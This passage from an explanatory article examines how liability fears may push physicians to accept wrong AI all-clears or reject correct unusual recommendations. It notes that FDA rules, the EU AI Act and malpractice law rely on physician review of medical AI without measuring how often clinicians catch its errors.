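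The incentive is more worrying when the AI wrongly reports that a scan is clear. In the group's earlier work, participants were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a bleed if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist may therefore risk less blame for accepting a wrong all-clear than for rejecting a correct warning, even though catching the AI's misses is one of the main reasons to have her review the scan.

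Fear of liability can also make physicians override the AI. If a physician believes that courts protect only standard care, she has a reason to reject any unusual recommendation, even a correct one. The ratings from the chemotherapy study suggest that rejecting it would give her little legal protection, but she may not know that.

It is unknown how strongly these incentives change real decisions. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* describes an experiment that varied whether the AI's results stayed in the patient's file, where a lawyer might later find them, but it reports that participants knew they faced no legal consequences.

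### What the rules leave unmeasured

Regulators and courts all rely on the physician's review, but they require little evidence that it works.

| Rule | Role of the review | Evidence required about it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Keeps the physician from relying primarily on the software | Information that makes review possible, and sometimes a usability test |
| EU AI Act | Allows people to notice problems and override the system | A design that permits oversight, and competent people assigned to it |
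| Malpractice law | Shows whether the physician took reasonable care | Expert opinion on one case, after a patient has been harmed |

The usability test comes closest to measuring the review itself. But when asked at the town hall what kind of test would show that professionals can review a recommendation independently, the FDA had no specific test to recommend. A developer could measure *c* by showing physicians wrong recommendations and counting how many they rejected, but not by asking them whether they understood the screen.

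The AI Act requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Lawsuits can't establish one either, because most malpractice cases end in settlements outside the public record, according to Penn State. The two invented hospitals whose clinicians caught 80% and 20% of wrong outputs could be using the same software with the same labelling and override button, and both the FDA's fourth condition and Article 14 would treat them the same.
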